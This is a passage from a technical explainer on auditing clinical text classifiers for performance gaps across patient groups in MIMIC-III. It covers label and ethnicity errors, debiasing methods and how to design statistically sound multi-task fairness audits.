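The 21-point gap was probably mostly chance. The better evidence for this is that the test set included only 29 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so 48.3% accuracy means 14 correct answers. If the true accuracy were 69.6%, a result this low would occur about 1.3% of the time. That is unlikely for one comparison chosen in advance, but Preston and colleagues compared several groups on eight tasks, so one such result is less surprising. When they tested the model on more than ten times as many patients from other locations, the difference fell below 3%.

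### Billing codes as the truth

Zhang and colleagues treated the hospital's billing codes as the true diagnoses, and say openly that they disregarded possible errors and biases in them.

Label errors can hide a gap. Suppose 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B have a disease. Doctors diagnose all 100 in A but only 60 in B. The other 40 never get a code, and their notes contain fewer clues because nobody was treating them for the disease.

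| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with the disease and a code | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged patients with a code | 80 | 48 |
| Flagged patients with the disease but no code | 0 | 8 |
| Recall according to the codes | 80/100 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% |
| True recall | 80/100 = 80% | 56/100 = 56% |

An audit would find no recall gap, although the true gap is 24 points. It would also count as false alarms the eight undiagnosed patients whom the classifier correctly flagged. Training makes the problem worse, because the 40 patients without a code are labeled healthy and the classifier learns to predict that similar patients are healthy too.

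Wrongly entered codes can also create a gap. Suppose all 100 patients in group B who had the disease were given its code, but the hospital also entered the code for 20 patients without the disease. A classifier that flagged 80 of the true cases and none of the 20 would have a true recall of 80% but a measured recall of 80/120, or 67%. The 13-point difference would arise because the labels count its correct decisions about those 20 patients as missed cases.

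Heart disease is a plausible case of the first kind. Many more men than women in MIMIC-III have a code for coronary atherosclerosis, and Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research on underdiagnosis of heart disease in women. If some of the women without a code are ill, the audit's recall for women is too high. Medicare pays hospitals largely according to coded diagnoses, which gives them a reason to code its patients thoroughly. If coding is less complete for other patients, part of the insurance gap could also come from the labels, but the audit provides no way to check this.

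The best-known example of label bias involves a different kind of prediction. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that predicted patients' future healthcare costs. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. According to Adam and colleagues, health systems that relied on it were far less likely to refer Black patients to the programme than similar White patients. Comparing the predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem, because the predictions could be accurate for both groups.

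Adam and colleagues also simulated how bias in labels can reach a model through notes. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients from MIMIC-III, randomly made half of them eligible for an imaginary treatment, and gave it to eligible White patients more often. A simple word-count model, with no pretraining, then learned to recommend the treatment from the notes, with explicit mentions of race removed. When the treatment rates differed by 10 points, the model's recommendations differed by about 3 points. When the rates differed by 30 points, the recommendations differed by nearly 10. The bias started in the labels, and the model could reproduce part of it because the notes still revealed race.

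To isolate label errors, researchers must establish the diagnosis independently of the code, usually by having clinicians read the records. The clinicians need to read records from every group, including patients with no code, because reviewing only coded patients can't find the undiagnosed ones. Even then, they may miss a disease that no doctor looked for.

Smaller reviews suggest that the effort is worthwhile. Preston and colleagues reread 50 of their model's apparent mistakes and found that the cancer registry was wrong in a large share of them. They estimate that the model's true AUPRC for tumour site was about 92% rather than 77%, but don't report whether the registry's errors varied by ethnicity. A Scottish team labelled 2,040 summaries by hand for *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* because hospital codes represent conditions such as falls, delirium and frailty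 poorly. None of these conditions is among the audit's 25 diagnoses, but they show that codes can be least complete for conditions that mostly affect one group, in this case older people.

### Who belongs to which group?

The records of which group each patient belongs to also contain errors. The audit dropped patients of unknown ethnicity from its ethnic comparisons. In the test set that Amir and colleagues rebuilt, 662 patients are of unknown or "other" ethnicity, almost as many as the Black, Hispanic and Asian patients combined (705).

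Patients without a recorded ethnicity may differ from the rest. Some may have arrived unconscious and died before anyone could ask. Suppose the test set has 11 patients with shock who are recorded as Hispanic, and the head catches 8 of them, for a recall of 73%. If four more Hispanic patients with shock have no recorded ethnicity, and the head catches only one of them, the true recall for Hispanic patients is 9/15, or 60%.

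The "other" group is so mixed that its low recall could come from one community, from several, or from poor record-keeping for patients who differ in other ways. Splitting it up would require more detailed records than the database contains.

Errors in recorded race or ethnicity can also change the measured gap. If true recall is 70% for White patients and 50% for Hispanic patients, but 20 of every 100 cases recorded as Hispanic are really White, measured recall for the Hispanic group is 54%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Random errors usually make groups look more alike, as they do here, but errors related to the illness or the prediction can widen or narrow a gap.

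Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, worked out this effect when analysts estimate ethnicity, for example from a patient's surname and neighbourhood. For recall, the size of the distortion depends on the average error in estimated group membership among the cases the model caught and the average among those it missed. Analysts can't calculate either average without knowing the patients' true ethnicity, but they can assume a plausible range for both and report the resulting range of gaps.

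MIMIC-III has no names or addresses, so this kind of estimate isn't possible there. But the hospital recorded ethnicity at every admission. An auditor could count how often the entry changes for patients admitted more than once, then repeat the comparison using only the patients whose entries agree. If the Hispanic recall gap changed a lot, errors in recorded ethnicity would be a likely reason.

### Too little data, or the wrong head

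A gap can also arise while the head is being trained. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag split a group's average error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error from a model systematically missing the best prediction, for instance because the model is too simple. Variance is the error from training on one particular sample of patients rather than another.

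If a patient's true risk of shock is 0.3 and we measure error by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, the noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If training the head on many different samples would give her an average prediction of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias is (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The expected error is then 0.23, and nearly all of it is noise, which training cannot remove.

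The split is useful because each part has a different remedy. Adding patients reduces variance, and using a more flexible model or a better representation reduces bias. Reducing noise requires more informative inputs, such as fuller notes or additional tests. A group whose notes omit symptoms would have more noise, and collecting more notes with the same omissions would not reduce it.

One can estimate how much variance contributes to the gaps by training heads on 10%, 20%, 40% and all of the patients and plotting each group's error. If the error for Hispanic patients is still falling at the full sample size while the error for White patients has levelled off, more data should narrow the gap. The audit has no such curves. Judging by the test set, its training data probably included around 50 Hispanic patients with shock and more than 1,100 White ones, so variance could well be larger for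 Hispanic patients. But signs of shock are much the same in everyone, and a head can learn many of them from White patients. Retraining with other random seeds captures only part of the variance, because the training patients stay the same.

The gaps may also come from how the final head is chosen from the trained ones. Zhang and colleagues chose by AUPRC, which can favour groups with higher base rates. McDermott and colleagues described this effect, and it can be large. Correcting a mistake where 2% of patients score higher raises AUPRC roughly ten times as much as correcting one where 20% do. If most of the highest-scoring patients are on Medicare, choosing by AUPRC will tend to favour a head that ranks Medicare patients well, even if another head ranks privately insured patients much better.

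The metric used to choose among the candidate heads could have contributed to the insurance gaps, but probably not much, since the candidates were all small networks trained on the same vectors. This would also be one of the easiest explanations to test. Anyone rerunning the audit could keep all the candidates, select one by AUPRC and one by AUROC, and compare their gaps.

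## Can the gaps be removed?

Researchers can narrow some of the gaps, but nobody appears to have shown a reliable way to remove recall gaps from classifiers trained on frozen representations of clinical notes. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove information about the patient's group from the representation, but most of the gaps remained. Other teams have changed the training objective, the thresholds, the training data or the wording of the notes. Some of these methods narrow the gaps by worsening predictions for the group that had better ones.

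### Hiding the group from the language model

Zhang and colleagues used adversarial debiasing, which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to predict the patient's gender from the start marker's vector, while BERT learns to produce vectors that make this difficult. The team did this during pretraining on the MIMIC-III notes, before training any heads, because they wanted a "debiased" model that others could use for any task.

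BERT reads two passages at a time during pretraining, and the passages can come from different patients, so there were two discriminators, a₁ and a₂. Training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{adv}}(a_1(J(h)), z_1) + L_{\text{adv}}(a_2(J(h)), z_2) + L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{NS}}$$

Here h is the marker's vector, z₁ and z₂ are the patients' genders, and L_adv measures the discriminators' error in predicting them. The last two terms are BERT's usual losses for hidden words and for pairs of passages. J passes h forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient (which determines the direction each weight moves) by −λ before it reaches BERT.

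If increasing one of BERT's weights would make gender easier to predict, it would reduce the discriminators' error, so ordinary training would increase that weight. Because of J, training decreases it instead. The gradient reaches the discriminators' own weights before it is reversed, so the discriminators keep getting better at predicting gender. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding gender and less on learning language. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1.

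They then froze the new model and repeated all 57 tasks. They also did this for language, ethnicity and insurance, hiding one attribute at a time. These are the numbers of significant gaps before correction for multiple testing:

| Hidden attribute | Recall gaps | Parity gaps | Specificity gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 13 → 9 | 25 → 25 | 20 → 20 |
| Language | 7 → 7 | 17 → 20 | 9 → 11 |
| Ethnicity, five groups together | 34 → 37 | 73 → 71 | Misprinted |
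| Insurance, three groups together | 68 → 64 | 123 → 122 | 118 → 116 |

After debiasing, only the number of gender gaps in recall fell noticeably, and chance could explain the drop. When Amir and colleagues retrained the heads for about half the tasks with 100 seeds, the number of gender gaps in recall had a standard deviation of 1.2. Two runs of the full audit could therefore differ by four gaps even without debiasing. For language, the number of recall gaps that remained significant after correction rose from one to five.

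The insurance result is not surprising, because the heads still received each patient's age, which is closely tied to insurance, as a separate input.

The method also didn't hide gender very well. Zhang and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict gender from the final representation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the original model. Training had made gender hard for BERT's discriminators to detect, but the new classifier could still detect it. The team suspects that their three-layer discriminators were too weak for a model of BERT's size. Another possible reason is that the discriminators seem to have used only the last layer's marker vector, while the heads used the last four layers.

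### What perfect hiding would do

If the method had worked perfectly, the vectors for men and women would have been statistically indistinguishable. A head using only those vectors would then give both groups the same distribution of scores and flag the same share of each at any threshold. Hiding the group perfectly would therefore reduce the parity gap to zero, but it wouldn't ensure equal recall and could create a recall gap when base rates differ.

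In the audit's data, 38.0% of men and 25.8% of women have a code for coronary atherosclerosis. If a head has to flag the same share of both groups, it could in principle find every woman with the disease by flagging 25.8% of each. But its recall for men would then be at most 68% (25.8/38.0).

Hiding gender can also weaken the medical information in the vectors. About 56% of the patients are men, compared with 65% of those with coronary atherosclerosis. A vector that clearly encodes the disease therefore helps the discriminators predict gender, and BERT can make that prediction harder by encoding the disease less clearly.

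Zhang and colleagues recognise this conflict and suggest using adversarial training during fine-tuning to target other criteria. The outcomes are known at that stage, so a discriminator could be trained only on patients who have the disease. If it couldn't tell men from women among them, the two groups' scores would have the same distribution and recall would be equal. They left this for future work.

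### Splitting the vector in two

A newer method moves information about the group into a part of the vector that the classifier doesn't use. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, train a model to divide its embedding into a "Fair Space", which the classifier sees, and a "Sensitive Space", which it doesn't. For each number j in the embedding, they calculate

$$b_j = \frac{V_j^{(s)}}{V_j^{(y)} + V_j^{(s)}}$$

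V⁽ʸ⁾ measures how much the number varies among examples with the same outcome, and V⁽ˢ⁾ measures how much it varies among members of the same group. If these are 2 and 6, b is 0.75. Numbers with a b above 0.5 go to the Fair Space, because they are more closely related to the outcome than to the group. A further penalty reduces any remaining statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the group.

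The method worked well on three frozen image models, but those tests all used photographs of celebrities' faces. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small layer on top of each frozen model and learned the Fair Space while predicting whether a person has high cheekbones. They then trained a new linear head on that space to predict age. With one of the models, DINOv2, the recall gap between men and women fell from 7.3 points to 0.5, and the parity gap fell from 23.5 to 9.1. Average precision stayed within 5% of the ordinary model's.

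It is unclear how much of this would carry over to clinical notes. The method's theoretical guarantee concerns the parity gap and holds only for linear heads. The audit's heads were non-linear networks, which could still recover the hidden attribute from the Fair Space. Training also requires accurate group labels. The improvement disappeared when 30% of them were wrong, which is a concern for a database with unreliable ethnicity records.

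The loss in accuracy also depends on how much the groups' base rates differ. In a controlled experiment, average precision fell by 0.9 points when the base rates differed by 5 points, and by 6.7 when they differed by 45. Some loss is unavoidable, because the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. For coronary atherosclerosis, the error rates for men and women would add up to at least 12.2 points if the parity gap were zero.

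### Penalising unequal scores

The training objective can also include a direct penalty for differences between groups:

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda R$$

R measures how much the groups' scores differ. Comparing all patients encourages demographic parity, comparing only true cases encourages equal recall, and comparing cases and non-cases separately encourages equalized odds.

In their 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues tested six such penalties at ten strengths on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The databases were MIMIC-III, the records of Stanford's hospitals, and insurance claims covering 8 million patients. The penalties usually made the groups more equal on the criterion each penalty targeted, but they almost always made predictions worse within the groups. For readmission at Stanford, one penalty nearly eliminated the differences in scores between age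 groups, but AUROC dropped sharply for every age group.

There were exceptions in both directions. A demographic parity penalty raised the AUROC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. But a penalty meant to equalise recall between men and women increased the difference it targeted from 0.0056 to 0.0069 on the study's scale. Penalties aimed at equal recall or equalized odds generally made predicted risks less accurate in each group, although the original models were fairly well calibrated.

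This study is only indirect evidence about text classifiers, because the Stanford models used some medical concepts extracted from notes and the MIMIC-III models used no notes. Pfohl and colleagues also note that training with strict limits on the gaps, rather than penalties, might reduce performance less.

### A different threshold for each group

A hospital can also change the thresholds without changing the model. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients whose risks a model predicts correctly, a threshold of 0.5 gives a recall of 52.5% in group A and 31.8% in group B. To close the gap, the hospital could also flag a random 57% of the 200 patients in B with a risk of 0.4. This would catch about 46 more cases in B, with about 68 more false alarms, and change nothing for A. But a patient in B with a risk of 0.4 would then have a 57% chance of being flagged, while a patient in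 A with the same risk would not be flagged.

The hospital would also need to know each patient's group when making the prediction, and decide what to do when the record doesn't give one.

Equalizing specificity as well is harder. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of healthy patients in both groups, 80% of sick patients in A and 70% of sick patients in B. If no threshold can raise recall in B without more false alarms, equal error rates at this level require lowering recall in A. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds does so with randomness. For one in six patients in A, it could ignore the score and give a flag with a probability of 20%. The share of healthy patients flagged in A stays at 20%, and recall becomes

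$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 80\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 20\% = 70\%$$

Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, applied this method to predictions of death and diagnoses in MIMIC-III. They used one model for notes, one for 17 physiological measurements, and a combination of both. The method generally narrowed the range of recall and specificity across groups but lowered AUROC. It sometimes widened the range for predictions of death when patients were grouped by insurance.

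The published plots are hard to interpret for small groups. The mortality test set had only 33 self-pay patients, and about four of them would have died at the overall death rate. Part of the drop in AUROC may come from how the team used the method. They gave it yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which discards the ranking among patients who received the same decision. When they used scores, performance fell less, but equality also improved less.

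### Making one group worse off

In the example with random flags, ten more of every 100 sick patients in group A go undetected, and nobody in group B benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is rarely justifiable, particularly in medicine, where lower recall in cancer screening means more missed cancers. Their objection doesn't cover cases where one group's loss is necessary for another's gain.

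The number of significant gaps can fall through levelling down as well as through real improvement. Zhang and colleagues don't report recall for men and women separately, so the drop from 13 gaps to 9 could mean that recall rose for one gender or fell for the other. They report a correlation of 0.996 between the original and debiased models' AUPRC across tasks, but this mostly shows that the same tasks are easy for both models. AUPRC still fell from 0.39 to 0.27 for conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical signalling.

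Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require recall of at least 75% in every group. Group A would keep its 80% recall, and the hospital would have to raise recall in group B by accepting more false alarms there or building a better model.

A related approach is to judge a model by its worst-served group:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \min_s U_s(h)$$

This rule selects the model h with the highest performance U in its worst-performing group s. Lowering recall in group A from 80% to 70% does not improve the result, because the worst group's recall stays at 70%.

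*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten methods for reducing bias, including adversarial ones, by training more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets. None of the ten methods was significantly better than ordinary training for the worst group's AUROC, the gap between groups or overall AUROC. Selecting among ordinarily trained models by the worst group's AUROC on validation data, rather than by overall performance, significantly improved results for the worst group on test data, with no significant loss overall.

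Narrowing the gaps by choosing model settings according to group performance may be harder with MIMIC-III notes, where Amir and colleagues found no significant benefit from choosing random seeds this way. Varying the settings gives a wider choice of models than varying the seed, but the validation data would still contain very few cases from the smaller ethnic groups.

One of the ten methods averages a model's weights during training and ignores group labels. It ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUROC, but was not significantly better than ordinary training. Zong and colleagues noticed that such methods can improve results for every group and still widen the gap. They suggest prioritizing the worst-served group in diagnosis, and equal performance when patients compete for scarce resources such as intensive care beds.

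### Adding data from elsewhere

More training data could raise performance in the worse-served group without lowering it in the other, but a hospital that has used all its own records must get more from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on the structured records of 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. They did this for 12 American hospitals.

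Adding data from another hospital changed accuracy for Black patients by an average of +4.2 percentage points with the best hospital, +0.6 with the median one and −4.1 with the worst. The +4.2 figure is too optimistic as a forecast because the team used the test results to identify the best hospital. Neither the share of Black patients in the added data, nor their number, nor their similarity to the original hospital's patients reliably predicted whether accuracy would improve.

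A better guide was the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If 16% of a group die and the model flags 10%, at least 6% of its decisions must be wrong. In minority groups, accuracy tended to rise when the added data reduced this difference. The aim is to bring each group's flag rate closer to its base rate, which conflicts with demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

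Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the scores after training. Choosing the right data mattered more than recalibration, and doing both generally worked best. But they mainly measured accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about recall gaps.

### Changing the words

Two approaches work on the language itself. One alters the vectors for individual words. Chen and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the directions in which gender varies, and did the same for race. They then removed that component, w_B, from each word's vector w:

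$$w' = \frac{w - w_B}{\lVert w - w_B \rVert}$$

The effects on the text model were inconsistent. Its AUROC for death fell from 0.84 to 0.79, while its average AUROC for the diagnoses rose from 0.77 to 0.83. For disorders of lipid metabolism, the combined model had a higher AUROC and smaller differences between ethnic groups. For death, the recall gap between insurance groups grew slightly. Removing information about gender or race shouldn't normally make diagnoses easier to predict, so the improvement may have another cause, such as the formula's rescaling of every vector to the same length, which can affect training. Testing vectors that were rescaled but not debiased would have shown whether this mattered.

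*Debias-CLR* (Romine and Cajita, 2024) reduced the association between ethnicity and clinical terms in representations of heart failure patients' notes. On a scale where zero means no association, one measure fell from 1 to 0.5, and another went from −1 to 0.3. Such associations are a poor guide to a classifier's errors, so these results don't show whether a classifier using these representations would miss fewer diagnoses.

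The other approach is to edit the notes. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that predict anxiety diagnoses from notes at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Among adolescents, the false negative rate was 9% higher for girls than for boys. Different base rates can't explain this gap, because the researchers matched each patient with anxiety to one of the same age and sex without it, so half of the girls and half of the boys had anxiety.

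Boys' notes were on average 500 words longer than girls' and used different words. Ive and colleagues replaced names with labels such as "person1" and gendered pronouns with "they". They also removed the sentences with the least distinctive vocabulary, which could help because the model processed at most 1,000 tokens per patient. These changes reduced the bias by up to 27%.

This is the most direct evidence that editing clinical text can narrow a gap in missed cases, but the best reported result closed only 27% of the gap. The model was also fine-tuned, so it is unclear whether the same edits would help a head trained on a frozen representation.

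## How should an audit across many tasks be designed?

An audit should first decide what size of performance gap would matter, then check whether each group has enough true cases to detect it. For rare conditions, most ethnic groups in the 57-task audit had too few. A better design would also pool information across tasks, report the size of each gap, and compare several text representations on the same patients. Even then, one hospital may have too few notes to measure recall for a rare disease in a small group.

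### How many cases are enough?

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, show how to calculate the number of patients an audit needs. For recall, with equally many true cases in both groups, their formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)]}{(d - d_0)^2}$$

Here n is the number of true cases in each group, r₁ and r₂ are the two recalls, d is the gap between them, and d₀ is the largest gap the auditor tolerates, which we set to zero for now. The z values are 1.96 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power, which is the chance that the test detects a true gap of size d.

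If recall is 70% in one group and 60% in the other, then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.21 + 0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 353$$

If the group with 70% recall is large enough that its recall is known almost exactly, the 0.21 term becomes negligible and the smaller group needs about 190 cases. At a base rate of 7.2%, the rate for shock in the audit, finding 190 cases takes about 2,600 patients. The test set that Amir and colleagues rebuilt had only 159 Hispanic patients.

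These figures assume a single comparison. If a group has only one real gap among 57 tasks, detecting it after correction for multiple testing requires about 780 cases in each group, rather than 353.

Cross-validation would let the audit detect smaller gaps without new data. The audit tested its heads on a fixed 15% of patients. A team could instead split all the patients into five parts and train five heads for each task, testing each head on the part left out of its training. Every patient would then be in the test data once. If the whole database has the same ethnic mix as the test set, this would give about 200 Black patients with shock, close to the number needed to detect a 10-point gap, but only about 70 Hispanic patients with shock. The smallest gap the audit could reliably detect between Hispanic and white patients would fall from roughly 40 points to 17. *Statistical and Structural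 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for gaps too small to detect in a group of a given size.

A team that collects new records can do better than random sampling by taking extra patients from small groups. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split samples each group in proportion to how variable the measure is in that group. If two groups have equal base rates and recalls of 60% and 70%, they should have nearly equal numbers of patients, whereas a random sample from the Boston hospital would be about 72% white.

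### Borrowing from other tasks

Many groups will still be too small for a separate estimate on each task. A multilevel model estimates all the gaps together, on the assumption that a group's gaps on different tasks resemble one another. In its simplest form, it moves each measured gap toward the group's average:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_t^2}\,(Z_t - \mu)$$

Z is the measured gap on task t, σ is its standard error, μ is the group's average gap, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps around that average.

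Suppose the gaps for Hispanic patients average −5 points and τ is 4. For shock, with 11 cases, the measured gap is −25 points with a standard error of 14. The fraction is 16/(16 + 196), or about 0.08, so the estimate is −6.5 points. If the standard error were 6, the estimate would be −11 points.

However, the model can miss a task that really is different. If the true gap on shock is −25 points, the model estimates −6.5, with a 95% interval of about −14 to +1, which excludes the true gap. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports this problem in education data, where Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander students averaged about two per state. Heavy pooling made the intervals more reliable for such small groups but made the estimates less accurate when the borrowed data came from dissimilar students.

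A regression can borrow more selectively. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, estimate performance for every combination of race, gender and age. Their model has a term for each attribute value, a term for each full combination, and explanatory variables such as earlier hospital stays. It minimises

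$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\,(\hat{\mu}_a - Z_a)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where a is a combination of attributes and the θs are the weights on the terms. With λ = 0, the model returns the separate estimate for each combination. With a very large λ, it gives every combination the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation.

One test of the method used hospital records of patients with diabetes. One sample of 5,000 included only six Hispanic women over 80. The regression was much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The simpler approach of pulling each group's estimate toward an average worked nearly as well. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) likewise found that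 combining separate and regression estimates gave more precise results than using either alone.

Even after pooling, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in false negative rates between subgroups, but the intervals were very wide. They attribute the result to small samples and don't treat it as evidence of equal performance.

Their other test, on speech recognition, shows why an audit must track who produced each observation. The data had 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent, the results supported an effect of combining race and gender beyond the two separate effects, but that support disappeared when they averaged by speaker.

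The 57 tasks reuse patients in a similar way. A multilevel model of recall could allow for this with a term for each patient:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{flag}) = a_t + b_g + c_{gt} + u_i$$

The model applies to patient i in group g who has the condition in task t. The term a is how easy the task is, b is the group's general advantage or disadvantage, and c is the group's deviation from b on one task, which the model shrinks toward zero. The term u accounts for notes that make all of a patient's diagnoses easy or hard to detect.

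### Bounds for many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate lower bounds on disparity that hold for all groups at once. They define a disparity as the difference between a group's performance and a target, such as the population average. In each bootstrap resample, they compute how far every group's disparity rises above its original estimate, rescale these errors to allow for group size, and keep the largest. They use the 95th percentile of these largest errors to set the margin they subtract from each group's estimate, which gives that group's bound. In large samples, every group's true disparity has a 95% chance of being at least as large as its bound, for all groups simultaneously.

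An audit could cover many tasks by resampling patients and recomputing the results for every task on each resample. It would then take the largest error across all groups and tasks. Resampling patients this way would preserve the overlap between tasks.

The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations with 100 or 200 observations, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held only 81% to 87% of the time. Recall is calculated only from true cases, so even a test set of thousands of patients can leave a recall audit with only 100 or 200 observations.

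Cherian and Candès limit the chance of even one false statement when certifying that groups' performance is acceptable. They use a less strict rule for flagging possible problems, which limits the expected share of flags that are false (the false discovery rate), because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate.

An audit of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, applied the flagging rule to records on 6,781 people. It looked for groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, and allowed 10% of flags to be wrong. Earlier work had shown a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants. This audit also flagged nearly every group under 25, so an audit by race alone would have missed much of the pattern.

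### Showing that a gap is small

The 57-task audit found no significant recall gap between men and women on 44 tasks, but that doesn't show the gaps were small. An ordinary significance test takes no gap as the default, so almost any classifier passes when there are too few cases.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains for insurance prices, the test assumes that the gap is at least as large as a stated tolerance. A model passes only if the confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own product, applies similar reasoning to software that helps decide whether a health insurer approves treatment in advance. It uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points and distinguishes three outcomes. These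 invented intervals show how the outcomes differ from significance:

| Interval for the gap, in points | Significant? | Compared with a tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to +2 | No | Within tolerance |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Within tolerance |
| −12 to +9 | No | Undecided |
| +2 to +14 | Yes | Undecided |
| +7 to +15 | Yes | Beyond tolerance |

The audit would count the second interval, where the gap is probably too small to matter, but not the third, where the gap could be 12 points.

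Showing that a gap is above or below a tolerance takes many more cases than showing that it exceeds zero. By the formula above, showing that a true 10-point gap exceeds 5 points takes about 1,400 true cases per group, four times as many as showing that it exceeds zero. Showing that two groups with equal recall of 70% differ by less than 5 points takes a similar number. At the base rate for shock, getting that many cases takes about 20,000 patients per group.

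The right test also depends on how the result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where a false accusation is especially harmful, from screening for early signs of one. Its screening tests allow more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer real violations. A hospital deciding whose records to review could use screening, while a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a product would need certification. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the disparity under current care.

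### Testing the audit itself

An auditor can check a method on artificial data in which the true disparities are known. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan) uses artificial patients with 16 diseases and 15 characteristics, such as race, insurance and housing. It measures each disparity as the larger of the recall gap and the false-positive gap.

Larger disparities were not always better supported by evidence. The disparity by race averaged 27 points and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while the disparity by food security averaged 19 points and was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine true cases on average, compared with 123 in the smaller food security group. Dividing each disparity by the smallest disparity the audit could detect raised the rank correlation with the number of diseases showing a significant disparity from 0.56 to 0.78.

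This ratio is useful for ranking but poor as a cut-off. For seven characteristics, the disparity was below the calculated detection limit but still significant for all 16 diseases, probably because the limit depends only on the smallest group, while the disparity may also involve larger ones. The limit is still worth reporting because it helps readers interpret non-significant results. For example, the 11-point disparity by age was never significant, but the limit for age was 33 points, so the test couldn't rule out a substantial gap.

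The part of *KAISEN* that looks for causes failed more seriously. It tests how much altering proxy variables (inputs that carry information about a patient's group) changes the predictions. It also measures how far the predictions differ from the recorded outcomes, as a sign of label errors. With a single cause and the right proxies, it gave the correct answer in all 144 cases. Roy and colleagues then gave it unrelated variables in 48 runs where the model caused a disparity. It identified the cause in none of them, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity to label errors in 12, with no sign that anything was wrong.

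The same could easily happen with clinical notes. An auditor who changed only "he" and "she" would miss the influence of words such as "husband" and "pale", which helped reveal race in nursing notes. Auditors should therefore list the words they tested next to any finding that the model doesn't use group information.

### Groups that nobody named in advance

The patients a model serves worst may not share any recorded attribute. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for such groups in chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart, then clustered 22,263 validation images into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and vectors from a separate image model. They assigned another 22,281 images to the same groups and measured errors on those images. Cherian and Candès recommend a similar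 split for any search, since a chance cluster of errors would seem real if tested on the data used to find it.

Recall ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and type of image. But this comparison exaggerates the advantage of the search, because the classifier's own predictions helped define the discovered groups. A cluster of images with high scores will automatically have high recall and low specificity. The group with 98% recall had a specificity of 2%, and it was the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images.

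Some of the groups were still informative. One was mostly men with a high body mass index, and the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients' images to a specialist. They couldn't link some of the other groups to any recorded attribute.

An audit of clinical notes could cluster the text vectors without using the risk scores, then compare the clusters by note length, ward, age and language. Low recall in a cluster of very short notes could point to a problem that comparisons by ethnicity would only partly reveal.

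### Repeating the 57-task study

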